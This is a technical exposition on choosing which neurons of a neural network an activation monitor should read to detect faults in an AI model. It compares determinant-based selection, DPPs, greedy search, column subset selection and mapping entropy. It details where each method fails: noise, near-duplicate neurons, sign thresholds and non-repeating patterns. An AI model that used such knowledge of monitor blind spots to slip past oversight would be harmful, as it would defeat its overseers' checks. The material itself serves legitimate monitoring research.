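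Using fewer bins is even simpler. With two bins per channel and 1,000 inputs, the bias falls to 0.0005 nats. Amjad and colleagues recorded only whether each neuron's output was above or below a threshold, and found that finer bins made no significant difference to their results. But they studied classification in small networks, so a monitor that depends on how strongly a channel fires might still need finer bins.

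More elaborate estimators use the distances between neighbouring data points or train a neural network for each estimate. *MIST* (Gritsai, Richards and colleagues, 2025) reviews these approaches and reports that existing methods perform poorly with small samples, many dimensions and high mutual information. It introduces a network trained on 625,000 artificial datasets whose mutual information is known. This network needs about half as many samples as the next best method to give reliable results. The tests used artificial data with 10 to 500 samples, so the network's accuracy on neural activations is an open question.

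The amount of computation depends on the search as well as on the estimator. Tschannerl and colleagues found that a straightforward calculation of mutual information for all pairs of a few hundred wavelengths could take days or weeks, and they developed a faster method. The 307,200 neurons of GPT‑2 XL form about 47 billion pairs. A search that adds one neuron at a time doesn't have to compare every pair, because after each choice it compares the remaining candidates only with the newest member. Choosing ten neurons this way takes about 2.8 million comparisons.

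## Choosing a varied set with determinants and greedy search

A determinant score for a set of channels depends only on each channel's variance and each pair's covariance, so scoring ten channels takes just 55 numbers. But it doesn't capture nonlinear dependence between channels.

### Volume and joint entropy

A channel's values on N model inputs, after subtracting their mean, form a vector in N-dimensional space. The vector's squared length is N times the channel's variance, and the cosine of the angle between two channels' vectors is their correlation. Duplicate channels therefore have vectors that point in the same direction, and uncorrelated channels have perpendicular vectors.

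Two arrows span a parallelogram and three span a slanted box. The volume is large when the arrows are long and point in different directions, and it is zero when one arrow is a weighted mixture of the others. The determinant of the covariance matrix Σ, which has variances on its diagonal and covariances elsewhere, is the squared volume divided by Nᵏ for k channels. For two channels with variances v₁ and v₂ and correlation ρ it is

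det Σ = v₁v₂(1 − ρ²)

If the channels jointly follow a Gaussian distribution, this volume also measures information. One Gaussian channel with variance v has an entropy of ½ log₂(2πe·v). A second channel adds its entropy given the first, and the same formula supplies it once v stands for the variance that the first channel can't predict. Each further channel works the same way. Summing the terms multiplies the unpredicted variances inside the logarithm, and their product is the determinant, just as the volume of a box is its base times its height. Chen, Ji and Saibaba (2026), in *Optimal Experimental Design for Gaussian Processes via Column Subset Selection*, give the formula, which for k channels splits into two parts:

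H(X_S) = ½ log₂ det(2πeΣ_S) = ½ log₂ det Σ_S + (k/2) log₂(2πe)

The last term is the same for every set of k channels, so the set with the largest determinant has the highest joint entropy.

Suppose three channels each have a variance of 1. The first two have a correlation of 0.9, and the third is uncorrelated with both. The covariance matrix of channels 1 and 2 has a determinant of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, while that of channels 1 and 3 has a determinant of 1. The difference in joint entropy is ½ log₂(1/0.19), or about 1.2 bits, which is the information that channels 1 and 2 share.

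For two channels, then, the determinant deducts the same amount as a pairwise penalty, but for three the deductions can differ. Let u and v be independent channels with a variance of 1, and let w = (u + v)/√2. Channel w shares half a bit with u and half a bit with v, so a penalty that averages the overlaps deducts half a bit. But u and v together determine w, so the determinant of all three is zero.

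### Drawing sets at random in proportion to volume

A determinantal point process (DPP) is a lottery over sets that favours large volumes. It draws a set S with probability

P(S) = det(L_S) / det(L + I)

where L is a matrix of similarities between channels, called the kernel, L_S is the part of it that belongs to S, and I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The denominator makes the probabilities of all possible sets add up to 1. Odile Macchi introduced the process in 1975 to model fermions, particles that repel one another. A version called a k-DPP draws only sets of size k.

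If the kernel is the covariance matrix of the three example channels and k = 2, the three possible pairs have determinants of 0.19, 1 and 1. The correlated pair is therefore drawn 0.19/2.19, or about 9%, of the time, compared with 33% for a uniformly random choice.

Sampling produces many different sets, but they score lower than the set chosen by step-by-step search. Kazma and Taha (2026), in *Connections Between Determinantal Point Processes and Gramians in Control*, drew 500 sets for each budget on simulated networks of 122 and 200 nodes. The 500 sets were all different, and their log-determinants were 63–84% of the value from step-by-step search. Kazma and Taha wanted spare sets ready in case a sensor failed. A monitor could use spares in the same way if retraining changed one of its channels.

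### Diversity Networks

Mariet and Sra (2015), in *Diversity Networks*, applied DPPs to neurons in order to make trained networks smaller. Their method, DivNet, takes two neurons in a layer and computes the mean squared difference d between their activations over the training inputs. The kernel entry for the pair is

L′ᵢⱼ = e^(−10d)

Their neurons were sigmoid units, which output values between 0 and 1. A difference of d = 0.1 gives a similarity of 0.37, and d = 0.5 gives less than 0.01. Mariet and Sra add 0.01 to the diagonal to make the matrix strictly positive definite, then scale it so that a draw contains the desired number of neurons on average. They found that this kernel worked much better than plain inner products of the activation vectors, which are closely related to the covariances above.

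The kernel gives every neuron the same diagonal value, so it doesn't penalize a neuron stuck at 0 for being uninformative, although the method tends to avoid picking two such neurons. An on/off neuron and its exact opposite have d = 1, so the kernel treats them as almost completely unrelated, even though either one determines the other. The determinant of their covariance matrix would be zero.

After the draw, DivNet fuses the discarded neurons into the kept ones. For each discarded neuron, it uses least squares to find the weighted mixture of kept neurons that best reproduces that neuron's activations. It then adds the discarded neuron's outgoing weights to those of the kept neurons in those proportions, so the next layer receives roughly the same inputs as before. This step needs no labels or retraining.

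Mariet and Sra trained five networks on each of three image datasets: MNIST, a rotated version of MNIST, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The MNIST networks had two hidden layers of 500 neurons and the CIFAR-10 networks had three of 1,000. DivNet gave these average test errors:

| Hidden neurons kept | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3% | 51% |
| 75% | 7% | 52% |
| 50% | 17% | 54% |
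| 25% | 29% | 62% |

The small losses on CIFAR-10 are less impressive than they look, because the researchers stopped training those networks as soon as the training error fell below 50%.

One baseline removed neurons at random, and another, importance pruning, removed those with the smallest average outgoing weights. Without fusing, sets drawn by the DPP had consistently lower errors than random sets of the same size. Importance pruning did well when it removed few neurons and badly when it removed many, but it didn't get the benefit of fusing.

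For a monitor, the most informative comparison is between DPP sets and random sets with fusing applied to both. A monitor leaves the network whole, so it needs neurons that can stand in for the ones it doesn't read, and fusing tests something close to that. DivNet still did better, but fusing also greatly improved the random sets. El Halabi, Srinivas and Lacoste-Julien (2022), in *Data-Efficient Structured Pruning via Submodular Optimization*, conclude from these results that most of DivNet's advantage comes from the fusing. Mariet and Sra also tried selecting neurons during training and found no significant advantage over random choice. All of these experiments measured how well a smaller network classifies images, not whether the chosen neurons would reveal a fault.

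Acharyya, Chattoraj and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Mechanical Analysis of Neural Network Pruning*, later worked out a case in which DPP selection must beat chance. A small "teacher" network labels random inputs, and a larger "student" network learns to copy it. The teacher has M hidden neurons, and after training each of them has the same number of student neurons devoted to it. The student is therefore full of duplicates. With a budget of k ≤ M, the DPP never draws two neurons from the same group, and the error after fusing is

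(M − k) · v² / 6

where v is the weight that the teacher gives to each of its hidden neurons. At k = M the error is zero. In their simulation with two groups of three, a random choice of two neurons would pick duplicates 40% of the time.

The proof assumes Gaussian inputs of unlimited dimension, a single hidden layer, no noise and this clean division into groups. It also uses an inner-product kernel, the kind that Mariet and Sra found inferior on real networks, though Acharyya and colleagues say that the analysis for the original kernel is similar. On CIFAR-10, Acharyya and colleagues found that removing connections at random gave lower errors than DivNet for the same number of remaining parameters. This counts against using DivNet to shrink a network, but removing connections doesn't help with choosing what to monitor, because a monitor has to read whole neurons.

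### Greedy search

Finding the set with the largest determinant is an NP-hard problem, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case in a reasonable time. Greedy search is the usual substitute:

1. Start with an empty set.
2. For each channel outside the set, compute how much the score would rise if that channel joined.
3. Add the channel with the largest rise.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the set holds k channels.

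With a determinant score, step 2 means finding the channel with the most variance that the chosen channels can't predict. The search first takes the channel with the highest variance. It then subtracts the part of every other channel that the first one predicts, takes the channel with the most remaining variance, and repeats the process.

There are 155,117,520 ways to choose 15 neurons from 30. Greedy search needs only 345 evaluations, because it evaluates every remaining neuron at each of 15 steps and the pool shrinks by one each time. Each evaluation can also take less computation if the search updates the previous step's results after each choice instead of recomputing determinants from scratch, as Ramon, Sarnoski and colleagues (2026) do in *Multifidelity Sensor Placement in Bayesian State Estimation Problems*. As with a pairwise penalty, the search needs only the variances and one new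 row of covariances per choice, not the full table of pairs.

The search can still make a poor first choice and never undo it. Suppose w in the earlier example with u and v has a variance of 1.1 instead, and the budget is two. Greedy search takes w first because its variance is highest, then adds u or v, and ends with a determinant of 0.55. The best pair is u and v, with a determinant of 1.

### The 63% guarantee

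Nemhauser and colleagues proved in 1978 that, for certain scores, greedy search always reaches at least

1 − 1/e ≈ 63%

of the best possible value. The score F must be zero for the empty set and must never fall when a channel joins. It must also have diminishing returns, a property called submodularity. If S is part of a larger set T, then adding a channel j to S must raise the score at least as much as adding it to T:

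F(S ∪ {j}) − F(S) ≥ F(T ∪ {j}) − F(T)

The proof is short. At any point in the search, adding all k channels of the best set would give a score at least as high as that set's, because adding channels never lowers the score. Because returns diminish, the separate gains of those k channels add up to at least the gap between the current score and the best one. At least one of them must therefore close at least 1/k of the gap, and greedy search picks a channel that does no worse. After k steps, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original, which is below 1/e.

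The score log det(I + K), where K is the covariance matrix of the chosen channels, meets all three conditions. Adding I amounts to assuming that the monitor reads each channel with independent noise of variance 1. Adding channel j to the set raises the score by log(1 + r), where r is the part of j's variance that can't be predicted from noisy readings of the channels already chosen. The score never falls because r is never negative, and returns diminish because reading more channels can't increase r. Ramon and colleagues prove the same two properties with matrix algebra.

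The plain score log det K also has diminishing returns, but it can fall. Adding a channel changes it by log r, with r now computed from noiseless readings, so the score falls when r is below 1. In the three-channel example, adding channel 2 to channel 1 cuts the determinant from 1 to 0.19. With I added to K, the determinant rises from 2 to 3.19. Kazma and Taha show that log det K never falls if all of K's eigenvalues are at least 1. This condition requires every weighted mixture of the channels, with squared weights adding up to 1, to have a variance of at least 1, which is usually not the case when some channels are near-duplicates.

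A drawback of adding I is that it gives duplicates some credit. Chen and colleagues write the information gained from readings with noise variance η² as ½ log det(I + K/η²). With η² = 1, an exact copy of a chosen unit-variance channel still adds 0.29 bits, because a second noisy reading helps average out the noise, while an independent channel adds 0.5 bits. With η² = 0.01, the copy adds 0.5 bits and the independent channel adds 3.3. A small η² therefore gives duplicates much less credit relative to independent channels, and the theorem holds for any η² above zero.

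Greedy search often does much better than 63%. In the example with u, v and w, it reaches 93% of the best log det(I + K). An analyst can try to improve the result by swapping chosen channels for unchosen ones, or by simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse set during the search. In Kazma and Taha's simulations, swapping a single node never improved on the greedy result. The guarantee covers only the score, so a set with a nearly perfect score can still miss the fault the monitor is meant to detect.

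### Reconstructing the channels left out

Column subset selection replaces volume with reconstruction. Let A be a table with one row per input and one column per channel. The task is to choose k columns, A_S, and a table of mixing weights T that minimise

‖A − A_S T‖²

the total squared error when the chosen channels rebuild all the others. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to compress a table, would give a lower error with k directions. But each of those directions mixes many channels, and, as *STAT* (2024) notes, it therefore doesn't directly indicate which ones to keep.

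Researchers have used the idea mainly to shrink networks. *Model Preserving Compression for Neural Networks* (2021) prunes neurons this way, and *STAT* does the same for transformers. *Syntactic vs Semantic Linear Abstraction and Refinement of Neural Networks* (2023) runs the greedy search backwards, starting with every neuron and removing them one at a time.

Choosing channels by reconstruction error favours noise less than choosing them by determinant. Suppose a layer has five copies of one signal and one channel of independent noise, all with a variance of 1. All six channels have the same determinant score as a first choice, because their arrows have the same length. The reconstruction error is 1 after choosing a copy and 5 after choosing the noise, so a copy is chosen first. The noise is still chosen second, because it is the only thing left to reconstruct.

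El Halabi and colleagues go a step further and reconstruct what the next layer receives:

F(S) = ‖AW‖² − min ‖AW − A_S W̃‖²

W holds the next layer's original weights, and the minimum is over all replacement weights W̃. Selecting a noise channel that the next layer ignores now brings no benefit. This criterion measures relevance without labels, but only relevance to the network's own computation, which may have little to do with the fault.

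The 63% guarantee doesn't carry over, because returns need not diminish. For example, if a third channel is the difference between two nearly identical ones, either of the two may predict little of it, while both together predict it exactly. The score has a weaker property, with a guarantee of

1 − e^(−γ)

where γ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how close the score comes to having diminishing returns. At γ = 0.5 the guarantee is 39%. El Halabi and colleagues could prove that γ is above zero when the relevant activation vectors are linearly independent, which in some convolutional layers held only for budgets of about 1% of the channels or less. The method performed well in those layers anyway.

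They tested it on three image networks without retraining them, and used 512 training images (about 1% of the data) to choose the neurons. On LeNet, a small network for MNIST, all three variants of the method beat every baseline, including random selection, even when the baselines also had their weights adjusted. On the larger ResNet56 and VGG11, two simpler scores that rate channels separately came close at most levels of compression. One used only the size of the weights, and the other used gradients. The researchers chose neurons within each layer without labels, but they divided the overall budget between layers by checking classification accuracy, which requires labels.

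The inputs used for the recording also matter. *SARATHI* (2026), a paper on pruning language models, argues that using one calibration dataset both to select neurons and to rebuild the weights biases the selection towards that dataset's subject matter. Its method selects neurons from the weights alone. A monitor built from recorded activations could have a similar bias if the recordings don't resemble the traffic it will watch.

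### Where large volumes mislead

Like variance, volume depends on units. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's activations by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's output unchanged but adds 3.3 bits to the score of every set that contains the neuron. Rescaling channel 2 this way in the three-channel example would raise the determinant of channels 1 and 2 from 0.19 to 19, and the near-duplicate would score higher than the independent channel. Mariet and Sra acknowledge that their kernel also depends on scale. Their sigmoid neurons' activations stay between 0 and 1, which limits the problem, but ReLU activations have no upper bound.

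The simplest remedy is to divide each channel by its standard deviation, so that only correlations count. This also helps a channel that fires on one input in a thousand, because its low variance no longer counts against it. But a channel with tiny, meaningless fluctuations now counts as much as any other. All channels also have the same variance, so the search needs another rule for choosing the first one.

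Determinants of covariances also miss nonlinear dependence. Suppose one channel takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and a second channel is its square. The first determines the second, yet their correlation is zero, so the determinant is the same as if they were independent. ReLU neurons and SAE features are often zero and therefore far from Gaussian, so the entropy formula gives only an upper limit on their entropy.

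Noise remains the most serious problem, because an independent noise channel is uncorrelated with every other channel. Suppose a layer carries three independent signals, each in dozens of neurons that have a correlation of 0.9 with one another, plus ten neurons of pure noise, and every neuron has a variance of 1. Once the search has chosen one neuron for a signal, the others in that group have at most 0.19 of their variance left, while each unchosen noise neuron still has all of it. With a budget of ten, at most three of the chosen neurons would carry a signal.

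## Choosing neurons by mapping entropy

Mapping entropy scores a set of neurons by how accurately the frequency of each activation pattern in the whole layer can be recovered from those neurons alone. In *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations*, Mele, Castagna and colleagues (2026) used it to choose neurons in small trained networks without labels. Because it compares whole patterns, it can detect nonlinear dependence that determinants miss. Adding a neuron that is independent of the others and active half the time does not improve a set's score. But mapping entropy can rank two nearly identical neurons above two unrelated ones, and in a large layer it may give every set the same score.

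### From proteins to neurons

Physicists developed the method to simplify molecules. A full simulation of a protein follows every atom, while a coarse-grained model keeps only some of them, and modellers had usually chosen which ones in advance. *An information theory-based approach for optimal model reduction of biomolecules* (2020) instead judged each choice of atoms by how much information about the full molecule it preserved. Giulini, Fiorentini and colleagues (2024) recount in *EXCOGITO, an extensible coarse-graining toolbox for the investigation of biomolecules* that the method was tried on three proteins, and that the parts it kept most often were heavily involved in binding to other molecules. The simulations didn't include those other molecules, so the method had identified these functional parts from statistics alone.

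That is encouraging for finding important neurons without labels. But the binding regions were easy to detect statistically because they moved a lot and tracked large energy changes across the protein. A rare fault in an AI model may produce a much weaker signal.

Aldrigo, Menichetti and Potestio (2024) extended the method to Hopfield networks in *Low-resolution descriptions of model neural activity reveal hidden features*. Hopfield networks are simple models of memory whose on/off neurons settle into stored patterns, with the connections between neurons set by a formula. Mele and colleagues then applied the method to networks that had learned their connections by training.

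### Computing the score

The calculation has six steps:

1. Run the network on a sample of inputs and record the activation of every neuron in one layer.
2. Keep only the sign of each activation, so that each input gives a pattern φ of pluses and minuses.
3. Count how often each pattern occurs. Its share of the sample is p(φ).
4. Drop some neurons. Full patterns that differ only in the dropped neurons now look the same and merge into one reduced pattern Φ, with a probability P(Φ) equal to the sum of theirs.
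5. Spread P(Φ) evenly over the Ω(Φ) full patterns compatible with Φ. This gives a rebuilt distribution p̄(φ) = P(Φ)/Ω(Φ).
6. Measure how far the rebuilt distribution is from the original.

The measure in the last step is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

S_map = Σ p(φ) log₂ [p(φ) / p̄(φ)]

The score is the average number of extra bits per input needed to record the patterns with a code designed for p̄ when their true frequencies are p. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. For a given budget, the best set of neurons is the one with the lowest score.

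The worked examples below are original derivations from this definition, except where a source is named.

### Which patterns are compatible

Step 5 is ambiguous, because "compatible" could mean every pattern that is possible in principle or only those that occurred in the sample. Mele and colleagues don't define the word, but Aldrigo and colleagues, whose work they build on, explicitly count only patterns that the network visited. The EXCOGITO software, which Mele and colleagues used for their larger layers, also works only with the patterns that the user supplies. Mele and colleagues therefore almost certainly mean observed patterns. Other work on molecules uses a broader count. In *Determining the optimal structural resolution of proteins through an information-theoretic analysis* (2023), Ω is the volume of all configurations that match the kept atoms.

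The choice can reverse the ranking. Suppose neurons 1 and 2 are identical, neuron 3 differs, and the sample contains four patterns:

| Pattern of neurons 1, 2, 3 | Original probability | Rebuilt from 1 and 3 | Rebuilt from 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| + + + | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| + + − | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| − − + | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| − − − | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.25 |

Neurons 1 and 3 tell all four patterns apart, so the rebuilt distribution is exact and the score is 0 bits. Neurons 1 and 2 leave two groups, each with a total probability of 0.5 spread over two patterns. The score is

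0.8 × log₂(0.4/0.25) + 0.2 × log₂(0.1/0.25) ≈ 0.28 bits

so the duplicates lose, as they should.

Now count all eight possible patterns. Someone who keeps neurons 1 and 3 has to allow for neuron 2 being either plus or minus. Half of each probability goes to a pattern that never occurs, and the score rises to 1 bit. The duplicates still score 0.28, so they now win. Holtzman, Giulini and Potestio (2022), in *Making sense of complex systems through resolution, relevance, and mapping entropy*, derive the general rule. For k neurons kept out of n, with two states each, the score becomes

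(n − k) + H(X_S) − H(X₁, …, Xₙ)

Only the joint entropy, H(X_S), depends on which neurons are kept, so the set with the lowest joint entropy scores best. Neurons that never change would therefore be chosen first, whereas a determinant score favours sets with high joint entropy. All counts below include only observed patterns.

### Avoiding exact copies without a penalty

The formula has no term for redundancy, but it indirectly discourages exact copies. A copy of a kept neuron takes up a place in the budget without changing the score, because it can't separate any patterns that the kept neurons had merged.

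Adding a different neuron may split some groups. The score then falls by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new rebuilt distribution and the old one. This divergence can't be negative, so replacing an exact copy with any other neuron never makes the score worse.

The same reasoning applies to redundancy among several neurons at once. *A multi-scale analysis of the CzrA transcription repressor highlights the allosteric changes* (2024) stresses that mapping entropy depends on all the kept units together. In the earlier six-channel example, (a XOR b) kept its full score under a pairwise penalty even after a and b were chosen. With mapping entropy, it would add nothing, because a and b already separate every pattern it could.

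### Unevenness instead of lost information

Although researchers describe mapping entropy as a measure of information loss, it doesn't count all the information that disappears with the dropped neurons. Rearranging the formula makes this clear:

S_map = Σ P(Φ) [log₂ Ω(Φ) − H(φ | Φ)]

H(φ | Φ) is the conditional entropy of the full pattern given the reduced one, and log₂ Ω(Φ) is its maximum possible value. The score is the average gap between the two. It measures how unevenly probability is distributed among the full patterns that merge into the same reduced one.

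Holtzman and colleagues prove that the gap is zero whenever the patterns within every group are equally likely, however many bits are lost. The six-channel example is an extreme case because its three fair bits produce eight equally likely patterns, so every possible selection scores 0. A monitor that read only a and its copy would get the same perfect score as one that read a, b and c.

For independent neurons, the gap gives each one a simple value. If every combination of their signs occurs in the sample, dropping neuron j adds 1 − H(Xⱼ) bits to the score:

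| Share of inputs on which the neuron is positive | Entropy (bits) | Cost of dropping it (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| never | 0 | 0 |

This ranking is the reverse of an entropy ranking, except for neurons that never change. It is useful for a monitor because fair-coin noise, which scores highly under entropy and determinants, now has no value, and a neuron that fires once in a thousand inputs moves to the top. But a neuron that fires that rarely by pure chance also moves to the top, and an independent signal that is present in half of all inputs has no value.

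Holtzman and colleagues found the same preference in a simulation of 20 independent units, ten of them fair and ten biased to different degrees. The best sets of ten units contained one fair unit and the nine biased units that sometimes changed, but not the tenth biased unit, which was always on.

### Near-copies

Exact copies are rare in trained networks, and near-copies behave very differently from exact ones. Suppose neurons 1 and 2 are each positive on half of all inputs and differ in sign on 2% of them, while neuron 3 is positive on half of all inputs, independently of the other two. A monitor that reads neurons 1 and 3 misses only 0.14 bits, which is the uncertainty about whether neuron 2 agrees with neuron 1. A monitor that reads neurons 1 and 2 misses a full bit, because neither neuron gives any information about neuron 3.

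The mapping entropy is 0.86 bits for neurons 1 and 3, and 0, the best possible score, for the near-copies, neurons 1 and 2. If neurons 1 and 3 are kept, each group contains one common pattern, in which neurons 1 and 2 agree, and one rare pattern, in which they disagree. Spreading the group's probability evenly treats the two as equally likely, which is badly wrong. If neurons 1 and 2 are kept, the patterns in each group differ only in neuron 3 and are equally likely, so spreading the probability evenly introduces no error.

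A single input can cause the problem, because Ω counts a pattern seen once the same as one seen 250,000 times. Suppose neurons 1 and 2 agree on all of a million inputs, which are divided evenly among four patterns. Every pair of neurons then scores 0. If the sign of neuron 2 changes on just one input, the score for neurons 1 and 3 rises to 0.25 bits, while the score for neurons 1 and 2, which are still near-copies, stays at practically 0.

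In real data, whether the method penalises a near-copy can depend on what else is in the list. Holtzman and colleagues recorded whether the largest Nasdaq stocks rose, fell or stayed level on each of 2,225 days. The list included two classes of shares in Google's parent company, which moved the same way on 94.3% of the days. In a market of ten stocks, sets with both classes scored at least as well on average as sets with only one. When the researchers added two more stocks, sets with both classes scored consistently worse.

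The best choice of neurons also depends on how many will be monitored. Aldrigo and colleagues searched Hopfield networks of 100 neurons for the best sets of 1 to 20. In networks with four or five stored patterns, the best sets of fewer than five neurons were tightly connected groups, largely cut off from the rest of the network. The best sets of more than seven were made up of neurons with weak connections to each other and often strong connections to the neurons left out. The two kinds of set rarely shared neurons, so a builder who decides to monitor more neurons may have to restart the search instead of adding to the existing set. In the networks of Mele and colleagues, the method also took its best pair from a single group of near-copies when the copying was even slightly imperfect.

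### When no pattern repeats

Mapping entropy depends on some patterns being more common than others. If every one of N inputs produces a different pattern, each pattern has a probability of 1/N. A group of Ω patterns then has a total probability of Ω/N, and spreading this evenly over the group gives each pattern 1/N again. Every set of neurons therefore scores 0, even the empty set, so the score cannot be used to choose between them.

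This can happen even in small layers. Thirty neurons have about a billion possible sign patterns. If they behaved like independent fair coins, a sample of 15,000 inputs, the size of one of Mele and colleagues' synthetic training sets, would have only about a 10% chance of containing a repeated pattern. Their scores on that task were well above zero, so patterns did repeat, and the neurons must have been far from independent and fair. *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) warns that even 20 on/off neurons risk having too little data, since 60,000 images supply at most 15.87 of the 20 bits their patterns can carry.

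Chance can decide the ranking even before every set of neurons scores zero. Suppose 1,000 inputs produce 999 patterns, one of which occurs twice. A set scores 0 if it separates the repeated pattern from all the others, and up to about 0.0006 bits if it merges that pattern with others, so the ranking depends entirely on how each set groups that one pattern.

A layer of GPT‑2 XL has 6,400 neurons, and two different passages of text would hardly ever give all of them the same signs. Most repeated patterns would probably come from repeated text. A language model like this computes its activations at each token from the text up to that point, so conversations that begin with the same instructions produce the same patterns over those instructions. The chosen neurons could then reflect duplicated text in the sample more than the model's behaviour.

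One way around this is to narrow the layer to about a dozen candidates with a method that needs less computation, although mapping entropy can't recover a neuron that this first step discards. Another is to group similar patterns and treat each group as one pattern. Giulini and colleagues describe this for molecules, whose exact atomic positions practically never repeat. The number of groups matters, because a single group for everything and a separate group for every observation both give a uniform distribution. Holtzman and colleagues use the data to find a number in between. For a neural network, the builder would also have to decide what makes two activation patterns similar, and that decision could change which neurons are selected.

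### Reading only the signs

Mele and colleagues use signs because this lets them count patterns without choosing bins, and because they expect any structure that survives to be robust. They acknowledge that using only signs may discard important information about magnitude. Signs also avoid the problem with units, since multiplying a neuron's activations by ten leaves every sign unchanged.

The information lost depends on the type of neuron. A ReLU neuron's output is never negative, so its pattern has to record whether the output is zero or positive. If the output varies between 1 and 10, the method treats the neuron as constant and gives it no credit for varying. Mele and colleagues' neurons give outputs between −1 and 1, and the method treats 0.01 and 0.99 as the same. Selection would miss a fault that makes an already active neuron fire unusually strongly. The monitor could still read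 the full value afterwards, but only if the method had chosen that neuron for some other reason.

Reducing activations to their signs also makes near-duplicate neurons look less alike. If two neurons follow a joint Gaussian distribution centred on zero with a correlation of 0.9, their values share 1.2 bits of information. Their signs agree on only 86% of inputs and share 0.41 bits. The disagreements mostly occur when both activations are close to zero, where the sign is least informative, and they create the kind of rare patterns that distort the score.

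Moving the threshold away from zero doesn't necessarily help. *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks* considers splitting each neuron at its median, so that it counts as positive on half of all inputs. The researchers judged this unsuitable for most neurons. It would be especially damaging for mapping entropy, because it gives every independent neuron a value of zero. The researchers instead used clustering to divide each neuron's values into two natural groups, which would capture the variation in the neuron that ranges between 1 and 10.

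### Searching for the best set

Mele and colleagues scored all 1,023 non-empty sets of neurons in a ten-neuron layer. This approach quickly becomes impractical as layers grow.

Greedy search is a poor substitute here because mapping entropy doesn't have diminishing returns, so the 63% guarantee doesn't apply. In the example with two near-copies and a fair coin, keeping any single neuron leaves the score at 0.86 bits, the same as keeping none, so all three neurons would tie at the first step of a greedy search. Keeping both near-copies lowers the score to 0.

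Mele and colleagues used simulated annealing for their larger layers. The search starts with a set of the required size and repeatedly proposes swapping one kept neuron for one that is not in the set. It always accepts a swap that lowers the score or leaves it unchanged. If the swap would raise the score by ΔS, the search accepts it with probability

e^(−ΔS/T)

where T is a "temperature" that falls exponentially as the search goes on. At T = 0.1, the search accepts a swap that raises the score by 0.1 about 37% of the time. At T = 0.01, it does so about once in 22,000 proposals. The early tolerance for bad swaps lets the search leave a poor set that no single swap would improve, and the later strictness makes it settle.

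The search may still end on a set that is better only than its immediate neighbours. Giulini and colleagues suggest 5,000 to 20,000 steps per run and recommend several independent runs. Aldrigo and colleagues made 48 runs for each budget and recorded how often each neuron appeared in the results. At 20,000 steps each, 48 runs need 960,000 evaluations, less than 1% of the 155 million needed to try every set of 15 neurons from 30.

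The raw score is hard to interpret because its typical size changes with the budget and the network. Giulini and colleagues therefore compare it with the scores of randomly chosen sets of the same size:

Z = (S_map − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the random scores. A strongly negative Z means that the search has found a much better set than chance would by this criterion. If no pattern repeats, σ is zero and Z is undefined, so the random sets also provide a quick way to find out whether the method can work on a given layer.

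## How selection performs on learned signals compared with fixed ones

In September 2026, Mele and colleagues found that mapping entropy, which picks perfectly among artificial copies of signals, can need two or three times as many neurons when a network has learned the same signals by training. This is the closest published comparison of fixed and learned signals. In larger image networks, training also weakens the link between how much a channel varies and how much information it carries about the task. All this evidence comes from analysing or shrinking networks, not from monitoring them.

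### Built copies and trained imitators

Mele and colleagues used a small "teacher" network and a larger "student". Each of the teacher's hidden neurons responds to its own direction in a random input of 100 numbers, with all the directions at right angles to one another. The student has five times as many hidden neurons as the teacher, so it has 10 when the teacher has 2 and 25 when the teacher has 5.

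In the fixed version, the researchers computed each student neuron's weights from those of one teacher neuron:

J = √(1 − η²) B + η v

B is the teacher neuron's weight vector, v is a random unit vector perpendicular to B, and η is the mismatch. At η = 0, every student neuron is an exact copy. In the learned version, the student began almost unrelated to the teacher and learned from examples the teacher labelled. Its average mismatch fell from about 1 to about 0.04, so it came close to copying the teacher exactly.

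For each budget, the researchers looked for the set of student neurons with the lowest mapping entropy, which measures how badly the kept neurons reconstruct the frequencies of the layer's sign patterns. They then checked how evenly the set was divided among the M teacher neurons:

Δ = (1 − largest share) / (1 − 1/M)

The largest share is the fraction of the set that belongs to the most heavily represented teacher neuron. Δ is 1 when every teacher neuron has equally many representatives and 0 when the whole set belongs to one of them. These were the smallest sets with a Δ of 1:

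| Student neurons | Teacher neurons | Exact copies | Trained student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 25 | 5 | 5 | 15 |

With exact copies, the method chose one representative of each teacher neuron without any information about the teacher. The trained students needed two or three per teacher neuron.

Students built with a mismatch of about 0.04 needed 4 and 15 neurons, the same as the trained students. The imperfection of the copies therefore explains the difference, and nothing else about training seems to matter in this case. This suggests that selection methods can be tested on artificial channels, as long as those channels are imperfect too. But the student learned from a network of its own kind, and a language model has no teacher whose neurons a builder could copy.

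Balance is also a stricter test than coverage. For the larger student, the best sets of about ten neurons had a Δ of about 0.875, meaning one teacher neuron had three representatives out of ten. Such a set could still include at least one representative of each of the five teacher neurons, so a monitor that needs only one neuron per signal might work with fewer than 15.

### Why near-copies use up the budget

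The perfect result with exact copies depends on a very small margin. A student that copies two teacher neurons produces only four sign patterns, each on about a quarter of inputs. If the four patterns were equally common, every set of neurons would have a mapping entropy of zero. In a sample of 30,000 inputs, the size that Mele and colleagues used, their frequencies differ slightly by chance. A pair that covers both teacher neurons is then selected by a margin of only about 0.00005 bits on average.

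Two neurons whose weight vectors meet at an angle θ have opposite signs on a fraction θ/π of these random inputs. If two near-copies deviate independently from the teacher, even a small mismatch of 0.04 makes them disagree on about 1.8% of inputs. These disagreements produce the rare patterns that make mapping entropy favour near-copies, as in the earlier three-neuron example.

With two independent groups of neurons, this effect can make the method miss one group's signal entirely. Suppose each group has two near-copies that disagree on 2% of inputs, and every combination of signs occurs in the sample. Keeping one neuron from each group leaves a mapping entropy of 1.72 bits, the same as keeping none, while keeping both neurons from one group halves it to 0.86. If the method can keep only two neurons, it therefore picks both from one group and none from the other.

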